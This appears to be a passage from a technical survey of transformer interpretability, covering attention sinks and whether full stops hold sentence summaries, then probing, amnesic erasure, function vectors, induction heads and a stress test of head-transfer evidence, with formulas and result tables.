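Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, asked why heads would want to do nothing so often. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many rounds of mixing the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. They bound how much a small change in token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers:

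$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each path is a route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. The term $\bar a$ is the attention weight along one step, summed over heads, plus a constant when the step carries a token's own vector forward, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in every layer, the weights on other tokens shrink to a fifth of their size. A path that moves between tokens in three layers then contributes 1/125 as much. The bound treats the weights as fixed, although changing a word also changes the weights.

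To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model. It spread much more when they left out the start token. Some of the increase may be general disruption, because a model can depend heavily on a token that opened all its training texts. In one of their own small models, removing such a token raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

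Training experiments avoid that problem. Models with about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more when trained on longer texts, which give them more tokens to mix. Sinks are also more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads that gave the start token over 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

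The two accounts are compatible. Avoiding over-mixing explains why heads stay idle, and softmax explains why an idle head must still put its attention somewhere. A sigmoid head can limit mixing without a sink by giving every token a small weight. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves part of this for a task in which the model must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. With softmax, at least one layer must, at some position without a trigger, put nearly all its attention on the start token. ReLU attention needs no sink because it can give every token a weight of zero.

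Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. Calling this head a "sink head" would describe where it attends most of the time but leave out its response to apostrophes.

Results from other kinds of model are mostly consistent with this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added a sink token to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The token still improved the models when the researchers forced its value to zero in every layer. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that short vectors can still matter. In two models that process sound and video, removing the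 largest dimension of the sinks' keys sharply reduced attention to the sinks and lowered test scores. But keys determine where attention goes, so removing that dimension forced the freed attention onto other tokens. We would also expect lower scores if the sinks had been keeping heads idle, so this result doesn't show that the sinks supplied content.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If sinks exist to keep heads idle, a model that can switch its heads off directly should need fewer of them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained such models from scratch. Their gate multiplies a head's output $o$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector $x$:

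$$o' = o \odot \sigma(xW)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the gate is 0.02, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. With the gates, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% on average across layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. The gates also improved the models. In a 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and a simpler version with one gate per head reached 5.79.

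OpenAI used a smaller change in its open models from August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites the paper by Xiao and colleagues. Each head has one extra learned number $s$, which competes with the logits $z_i$ of the real tokens:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\exp(s) + \sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the software discards the share that goes to $s$ and doesn't rescale the rest, so a head's weights can sum to less than one. In the earlier example of "scared winged creature", with logits of 4, 1 and 0, setting $s$ to 0 gives "scared" a weight of 0.92, close to the 0.94 it had without the extra term. If we subtract 10 from every logit, so that nothing matches well, ordinary softmax still gives "scared" 0.94, but the new formula gives it 0.0025. In these models, a large attention weight means that a token matched well by the head's own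 standard.

The extra number may not replace everything a sink does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found sinks on the start token in gpt-oss-20B, stronger in some layers than in others. The paper suggests that this is because the extra number has no value vector, so a head can add the same fixed vector at many positions only if a real token supplies it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gave the heads of GPT-2 both an extra key and an extra value, and most of their attention moved to this pair. These results suggest that some sinks supply a fixed signal rather than nothing, which matters when interpreting full stops.

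It would also be useful to train retention gates on models with these built-in exits, because their heads have less need to put unused attention on full stops. If the gates still kept full stops for a long time in some heads, unused attention would be a less likely explanation.

### Sinks at the start of a text and in the middle

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the smallest GPT-2 model produces its sink. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each word vector. The multi-layer perceptron in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large entries. In later layers, the key matrices convert those entries into keys that match a constant GPT-2 adds to every query. Each token's query therefore matches the first token's key, whatever the two tokens are.

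They tested this on 300 short texts of prose, math and code, changing one part of the model at a time. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the constant from every query | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
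| Remove the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Remove the three parts of the key matrices that read the enormous entries | 0.367 |
| Remove three random parts of the key matrices | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the sink depends almost entirely on position rather than on the word. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component of GPT-2's circuit is missing from some models that still have sinks, so sinks must form differently in those models. Many newer models, for example, add no constant to their queries. A researcher therefore can't identify sinks in Qwen3-4B by looking for GPT-2's circuit.

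Sinks in the middle of a text are more relevant to full stops. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched 11 model families for tokens that become sinks partway through the network. They found such tokens in six families from Alibaba's Qwen team, including Qwen3, and in DeepSeek-14B, but not in CodeLlama or several others. In one math solution, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary in DeepSeek-14B until layer 22. The multi-layer perceptron in that layer then gave them very large vectors that pointed almost the same way as the start token's. In later layers, their keys and values were short, like the start token's.

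These secondary sinks lasted for 2 to 22 layers. They attracted less attention than the start token and appeared at the depth where the start token's sink was weakest, so they may partly replace it. They were usually tokens with little meaning of their own. Their vectors began to separate from those of other such tokens a few layers before layer 22, so earlier layers had mostly determined which tokens layer 22 would turn into sinks.

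This makes it more plausible that the full stops in layer 27 of Qwen3-4B are sinks. The model belongs to an affected family, the layer is in the second half of the network, and the text was a solution to an AIME24 problem, the kind of text in which Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks. But they also report that these sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more common with size and math training, so a model with 4 billion parameters may have few.

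As a first check, a researcher could apply their search method, which takes little compute, to the full stops that the head retains. The method flags a token when its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start token's, where 1 means the same direction. A flagged full stop could still hold some information about its sentence, because at a similarity of 0.95 the component of its vector perpendicular to the start token's is 31% as long as the whole vector.

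### A test of what a sink contributes

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct test in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. They distinguish two uses of a sink that look the same in an attention map. In a no-op, a head attends to a token with a value near zero and so adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, it attends to a token with a normal-sized value and so adds much the same vector at many positions.

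Two mathematical results link these uses to things a researcher can measure. Suppose every token in some group gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to a sink, and the head's output for each of them is no longer than $\delta$. If the longest value vector has length $V_{\max}$, the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

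With $V_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the norm of the sink's value vector can be at most 0.17. A head that puts 90% of its attention on one token can have near-zero output only if that token's value vector is small, because the other values have too little weight to cancel a large one. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the limit is 1.6, which excludes nothing because it is above $V_{\max}$. The result therefore applies only to heads that concentrate on one token. A head that spreads its attention over ten full stops could have near-zero output by other means.

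The other result concerns broadcasting. If nearly all attention goes to one token with a normal-sized value, the head adds roughly the same vector everywhere, in slightly different amounts. A table of what it adds at each position then has a rank close to one, meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of a single vector. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank,

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U \rVert_2^2}$$

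where $U$ is that table, the numerator is the sum of its squared entries and the denominator is the part that a single direction accounts for. The result is 1 if one direction accounts for everything.

They checked both ideas on small networks trained for the purpose. In the no-op task, a network with one head read 32 random vectors and had to leave some unchanged and erase the others. Tokens that were to stay unchanged gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated first token, compared with 1.2% for tokens that were to be erased. The first token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's. Setting it to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500, which shows that the attention could carry information but the first token supplied almost none.

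In the broadcast task, a two-layer network had to find the vector that pointed furthest in a certain direction, rotate it, and add the result to every token. Both layers learned to give over 90% of their attention to the right token. Fesser and colleagues then replaced that token's value with the value from the corresponding token in another example. If the value carried the content, the network should add the other example's vector. It did so when the value was replaced in the second layer, where the error measured against the other example's answer fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting an ordinary value from the other example changed the output by about as much, but in the wrong direction, and the error rose to 2.123.

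In the first layer, the same swap barely moved the output toward the other example, with an error of 1.868. Yet setting the value to zero in that layer ruined performance on the original task, raising its error from 0.048 to 4.365. So a token can attract most of the attention, have a normal-sized value and be essential to the network without carrying the information a researcher expects. A large effect from deleting full stops would therefore show that the model depends on them, but not that they hold summaries.

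### What the test found in vision models

The pretrained models that Fesser and colleagues studied all process images. In one large model, DINOv2-G, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, while sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates with a rank close to one.

Interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing the short values changed the model's final description of the image very little, while replacing them with ordinary values changed it a lot. Zeroing the normal-sized values had a large effect, but replacing one with a sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. In the heads tested, then, these sinks broadcast largely the same signal for every image rather than a summary of it. A similar fixed signal may explain the remaining sinks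 in gpt-oss.

Adding output gates to a vision model reduced sinks with short values from 0.25 to 0.00 per image but increased sinks with normal-sized values from 0.09 to 3.80. Each figure comes from a single training run. The increase appeared under both a strict and a lenient counting rule, but the reduction depends on the lenient one, because the model without gates had almost no short-value sinks under the strict rule. If language models behave the same way, any sinks that remain in a gated model are more likely to be contributing to the layer's output.

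### How the test would apply to full stops

Researchers have so far applied only parts of this test to language models, mostly to the first token. Gu and colleagues showed that a sink works well with a value of zero but not with a long value. Barbero and colleagues found short start-token values in a head that switches between active and idle, and Wong and colleagues found short values in sinks in the middle of a text. All three findings suggest that these sinks act as no-ops. None of these studies replaced a full stop's value with one from another text, which would reveal a summary.

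The vision results show that the step is needed to separate three possibilities. The table shows how the head's output should change under each one if a researcher holds the attention weights fixed and alters only the values at the full stops.

| Change to the values at the full stops | Unused attention | A fixed signal | A summary of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | Small | Large | Large |
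| Replace them with values from full stops in another text | Small | Small | Large |
| Replace them with values from ordinary words | Large | Large | Large |

Only the swap with another text can distinguish a fixed signal from a summary. A large change would still need a follow-up, because full stops might differ between texts in ways that have little to do with content, such as position. It would be stronger evidence of a summary if the model's answer moved toward the content of the other text, as it did in the broadcast task.

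The rank measure also needs adapting, because an image model often has one sink that all positions share, whereas a long text has many full stops, each of which may serve the sentences just after it. If the full stops hold different summaries, the head adds different vectors in different parts of the text, so the rank over the whole text should be well above one, whereas a fixed signal should give a rank close to one. For a head that keeps full stops, a normal-sized value with a rank near one over the whole text would be evidence against summaries.

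In a model such as Qwen3-4B, where several query heads share each set of values, the researcher would also have to make these changes for one query head at a time. One head might read summaries from the same full stops that another uses as a sink.

### Models trained to store summaries

Training can make a token hold a summary. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) added a few special tokens after a prompt and prevented later tokens from attending to the prompt itself. Information from the prompt could reach later tokens only through the added tokens, so the model learned to store what it needed there. SepLLM creates a similar pressure to store information in ordinary separators, because it lets each token attend to little else in the distant text.

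These methods show that a few stored states can replace a longer passage, so a head that keeps full stops might work well with a small cache. But the restriction forced these models to learn to write summaries. TRIM-KV trains its gates while leaving the model's weights fixed, so the model can't learn to store anything new at full stops. If the full stops in layer 27 hold summaries, the model must have learned to write them during ordinary training, when every token could attend to all the earlier text.

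### Removing or erasing punctuation

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested ordinary models for this behavior by deleting punctuation, articles and other common function words from their input. Scores fell on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and on BABILong-4k, which requires the model to find and combine facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens. They also fell when GPT-4o chose the deletions and was told to keep words whose removal would change the meaning. The paper concludes that models often store information about the context in such tokens.

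The drop in scores from deleting full stops is weak evidence that full stops store summaries. Text without punctuation is harder to divide into sentences, and models see little of it in training. Deleting the full stops also removes any attention sinks on them. Either effect would lower scores even if full stops stored no summaries.

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* left the text intact but set the model's internal vectors at chosen tokens to zero. Doing this to full stops and question marks ruined GPT-2's answers to questions, which could mean that the model had lost either its sinks or its summaries. But GPT-2 still answered well when the researchers kept the vectors at those punctuation marks and zeroed almost all the others in layers 7 to 11. A sink that holds no content couldn't supply an answer, so some of the punctuation marks must have held the relevant information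 by then.

It is less clear which punctuation marks held the information. A question mark often comes just before the answer, so its vector may contain a nearly finished answer instead of a summary of the question. Keeping only the full stops would distinguish these possibilities. The finding also didn't generalize well to the other models. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient only in the first and last layers, and necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was never both sufficient and necessary in the same layer. Punctuation in Gemma could therefore hold enough information for the answer while other tokens held it too. So a head that retains full stops could be reading real content there without being essential.

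### Moving sentiment from one full stop to another

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence for summaries, because its experiment resembles the swap between texts. The researchers took short stories about what people like and dislike, replaced the model's internal states at commas or full stops with states from a story with different feelings, and measured how much the prediction changed. In the comma experiment, they also froze the attention weights, so the change couldn't come from heads attending to different places. Swapping the states would have had no effect if those tokens held nothing, or the same fixed signal in every story.

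The researchers then compared the effect of changing the full stops with that of changing the phrases that expressed the feelings, and varied the amount of irrelevant text in between.

| Irrelevant tokens after the phrase | Effect of the full stops relative to the phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

When the phrase was recent, the model relied mostly on the phrase. After 22 more tokens, it relied slightly more on the full stops. We would expect this if the model used full stops as summaries of distant text, which would make them worth keeping after a gate evicts the words before them.

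This result is only weak evidence about the head in Qwen3-4B. Whether someone likes something is a simple property, and a full stop could store it without storing the names, quantities and steps of an argument that a math solution depends on. The distances in the experiment were also short compared with the thousands of tokens in such a solution. The experiment changed whole internal states, which many heads read, so it doesn't identify the heads that use the information.

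A full stop can summarize its sentence only if heads in earlier layers have copied information from the sentence into it. Clark and colleagues used this requirement to argue that BERT's separators were not summaries, since they attended mostly to other separators. The sentiment experiment shows that some of this copying happens in ordinary language models. The same check on Qwen3-4B would show whether its full stops attend to the words of their own sentences before layer 27.

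A full stop could be a summary token in one layer and a sink in another. The secondary sinks in DeepSeek-14B had ordinary vectors and values for more than 20 layers before they changed. If some of them were full stops, heads in those earlier layers could have read sentence content from them, while heads in later layers used them as sinks. Tests of a full stop therefore have to use the values from the same layer as the head that keeps it, since evidence of a summary in layer 15 wouldn't explain why a gate retains the token in layer 27.

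## Probing heads and moving their activations between prompts

Researchers often study what information a head carries by starting with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. If a probe can be trained to distinguish addition prompts from subtraction prompts using a head's output, the output contains that information, but the model may not use it. One way to test whether it does is to erase the information. A more demanding test is to move the head's output into another prompt and check whether the model then performs the first prompt's operation.

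### Reading a property from a head's output

A linear probe multiplies a head's output $o$ by a matrix $A$, adds an offset $b$ and turns the results into a probability for each label:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A\,o + b)$$

Training fits $A$ and $b$ to labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. A nearest-centroid probe, which is even simpler, averages the outputs for each label, then gives a new output the label with the closest average. If addition prompts average (2, 0) and subtraction prompts average (0, 2), the probe labels an output of (1.5, 0.4) as addition.

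A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Each word gets one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "river" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for ELMo, an older recurrent language model.

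| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so it mostly added capacity to memorize. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used word identity to predict the tags.

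Two papers criticize this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the task rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.48% of random tags right. That would make it the least selective probe compared, but other tests had suggested the opposite, so the paper questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

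Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would work after a transfer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

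### Erasing what a probe can read

Even a selective probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final vectors, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another. They repeated this until no classifier did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered vectors.

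They used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any removal would do. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could account for the damage.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows what happened afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after erasing it | Words predicted after removing random directions |
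|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected phrase boundaries more easily than grammatical relations, yet erasing phrase boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the damage from erasing a property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

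In this test, BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid them, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries somewhat, though far less than a probe accuracy of about 85% might suggest.

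The erasing method was also crude. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which explains why removing random directions was almost as destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties, and random removal did more damage than the original method for two of them. The paper then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest. Erasing detailed parts of speech this way removed 45 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. BERT evidently uses parts of speech, but much less than the original drop to 12.3% suggested.

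### Probing for retrieval and calculation

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to look for heads with broader functions. GPT-4o split 570 reasoning questions into 3,402 steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieving information from the text, recalling stored knowledge, or calculating. People then checked the steps and labels.

The probe takes the outputs of all heads at once, averaged over up to five important tokens in the model's answer. It reduces each head's output to 64 numbers and passes them all through a hidden layer of 512 units. In six models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters, it predicted the correct function for 75% to 85% of the test steps. Ma and colleagues then multiplied each head's activation by the gradient of the probe's score for a function. The result estimates the head's contribution to the probe's prediction,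 which can differ from its contribution to the model's answer.

A probe of this size can memorize a great deal. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the probe's hidden layer has about 34 million weights, and the training set had roughly 2,700 steps. The paper reports no control task. The probe might also recognize a function from the type of answer or the order of the steps, since calculation steps usually have numbers as answers and retrieval steps tend to come before decisions. Shuffling the labels among steps at the same place in the sequence would test whether the probe relies on order.

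To test the selected heads, Ma and colleagues masked them by scaling their outputs down to almost nothing, then counted how many answers stayed similar by several measures. The table shows the share of answers that were unaffected when they masked the heads for one function or an equal number of random heads.

| Masked heads | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
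|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mattered mainly for its own function, which is good evidence that different heads serve different functions. The separation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where masking the retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than masking the recall heads did. By a second similarity measure, COMET, masking the recall heads had the larger effect.

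The evidence for calculation heads is weaker. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking them left 80.1% of calculation answers unaffected, while masking random heads left 69.7% unaffected. Masking 99 calculation heads in Qwen3-4B cut accuracy on 100 GSM8K math problems from 91% to 37%, but the paper gives no figure for random heads on that test. Sok and colleagues caused a similar drop in the same model by removing heads with high sink scores, so a large loss on GSM8K doesn't show that the masked heads did arithmetic.

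### How a retention gate compares with a probe

A TRIM-KV gate closely resembles a probe, and its hidden layer is the same size as the one in the *Cognitive Mirrors* probe. But a probe learns from labels that people chose, while a gate learns from the model's own output and the next token, under a memory limit.

Gates could also memorize, since a network that can learn a random tag for every word can learn a retention score for every word too. A gate might learn that full stops are usually worth keeping in its training text and score them highly regardless of context. A test similar to the position control would shuffle the scores among occurrences of the same word within each head. If the gated model did just as well, the gate would have learned a ranking of words that doesn't depend on context. That ranking could still differ between heads and reveal something about them, but it wouldn't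 show that a head keeps a particular full stop because of the information stored there.

Comparing layers carries the same risk. If words are easier to recognize in early layers, as in ELMo, the gates in those layers may sort tokens by vocabulary more than later gates do, even if the heads don't differ in that way.

Probes can detect information that the model doesn't use, and this problem applies only partly to learned importance scores. A gate receives the whole vector that enters its layer, including features that its head doesn't use. Those features could indicate a math problem and change the gate's scores, so the information a gate uses is a poor guide to the information its head uses. The score itself is more closely tied to what the model uses than a probe's label is. Keeping a token that no later computation uses takes up space and improves nothing, so training pushes the gate to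 score that token low. Training a probe for phrase boundaries applies no such pressure, so the probe can succeed even if the model never uses them.

Gates also don't require people to choose categories in advance. A probe trained on eight functions must assign every step to one of the eight, whereas a gate can produce a pattern that nobody expected. People still choose categories later, when they look at the retained tokens and call a head a "number head", and they need a baseline for that label just as they do for a probe.

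### Function vectors

Activation transfer copies an internal activation from one prompt into another to see whether its supposed function goes with it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, made this work for simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. They gave a model prompts with ten examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the task reliably, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's effect is the increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

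$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the prompt with shuffled answers, $a_h$ is the head's output, and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is its average for task $t$. Todd and colleagues selected the heads with the largest average effects over many tasks, which meant 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector:

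$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only items that the model answered correctly when it saw ten proper examples.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
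| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of X 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector simply makes likely answers more probable, for example by promoting the names of capitals. They built new vectors that promoted the same top 100 words. With these vectors in place of the originals, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, so promoting likely answers explains more of the effect on the capitals task. Function vectors also lost most of their effect in late layers, which suggests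 that they trigger later layers to carry out the task.

Moving activations between prompts gives much stronger evidence of a role than probing does, but the evidence applies to a group of heads and doesn't identify a unique group. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected ten heads using a different method from that of Todd and colleagues. On a language task, only two of the ten were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method, yet each set reached a best score of 0.40.

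A vector can also trigger a task even if the model doesn't normally produce that vector. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly to make correct answers more likely. At every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors outperformed vectors extracted from the model's activations, and they still had some effect in late layers, where the extracted ones mostly failed. Similarly, retention gates that improve a model's accuracy may not reflect how the model normally works.

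### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score.

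This relationship probably made earlier ablation studies misleading. Removing induction heads lowers accuracy on tasks taught by examples, but some of those heads also score highly as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of each kind, except those that were also in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

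The result changed when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more on this measure, although the gap shrank as model size increased. The two groups had used the term "in-context learning" for different abilities.

A head's role can also change as the model trains. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

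These findings matter for interpreting retention scores because two heads could use the same example answers for different purposes. One might copy an answer while the other works out what the examples have in common. If their gates kept the same tokens, their retention scores would make them appear to have the same role.

### Quirke's stress test

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether success on easier tests predicts success at transfer. He studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

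- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read the type of task from the head's output.
- **Repair in the same prompt:** after the head's removal, restoring its original output undoes the damage.
- **Transfer to another prompt:** moving the head's output makes the model carry out the operation from the source prompt.

To test whether heads were necessary for a task, Quirke zeroed them and compared the damage to that task with the largest damage to any other. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, including a factual-recall task as a control, he found a set of five heads whose removal mainly affected the target task. Nearest-centroid probes on such sets identified the type of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. However, random heads from the same layers separated the types at least as well, so high decodability was common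 among heads and was little evidence of anything particular to these sets.

For repair, he restored the original output either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's tokens, which shows when the model needs the head. The share of damage repaired is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $D$ is the loss in log-probability of the right answer. One arithmetic head in Qwen had an $R$ of 0.02 at the prompt and 1.00 at the answer, so it seems to help produce the answer. Further tests showed that removing it harmed answers about clock times just as much, so it wasn't specific to arithmetic.

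Transfer needs controls because a head's output contains more than the requested operation. In one control, the source and target prompts ask for the same operation in different contexts. In another, they have the same answer but ask for different operations. If either control changes the scores as much as the main test, the operation didn't cause the change. Quirke also put a prompt's own activation back into it to check that the procedure did no damage, and tested random changes of matching size. He counted a transfer as successful only if it changed which answer the model ranked first, and did so more than the controls.

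### Addition and subtraction of clock times

Qwen's heads for clock times looked promising. Removing the top five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts its probability to about 15% of what it was. The largest loss on any other task was 0.486 nats. The most important of the five was head 0 in layer 0. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%, so the head affects the answer mainly while the model reads the question.

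Suppose the source prompt asks for the time three hours after 4:00, and the target prompt asks for the time three hours before 4:00. If the head's output carries the instruction to add, moving it into the target should make 7:00 more likely. In Quirke's tests, moving the output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 (a factor of about 3.4 in probability). But the increase was larger, at 1.338 (a factor of about 3.8), when both prompts asked for the same operation. Wrong and even impossible answers also became more likely.

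The head evidently moved general information about the source prompt, not an instruction to add. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it can only mix the vectors of individual words. Without the control, the increase of 1.209 would have looked like evidence that the head carries the operation.

The table shows this head along with others that the models also needed mainly while reading the prompt.

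| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
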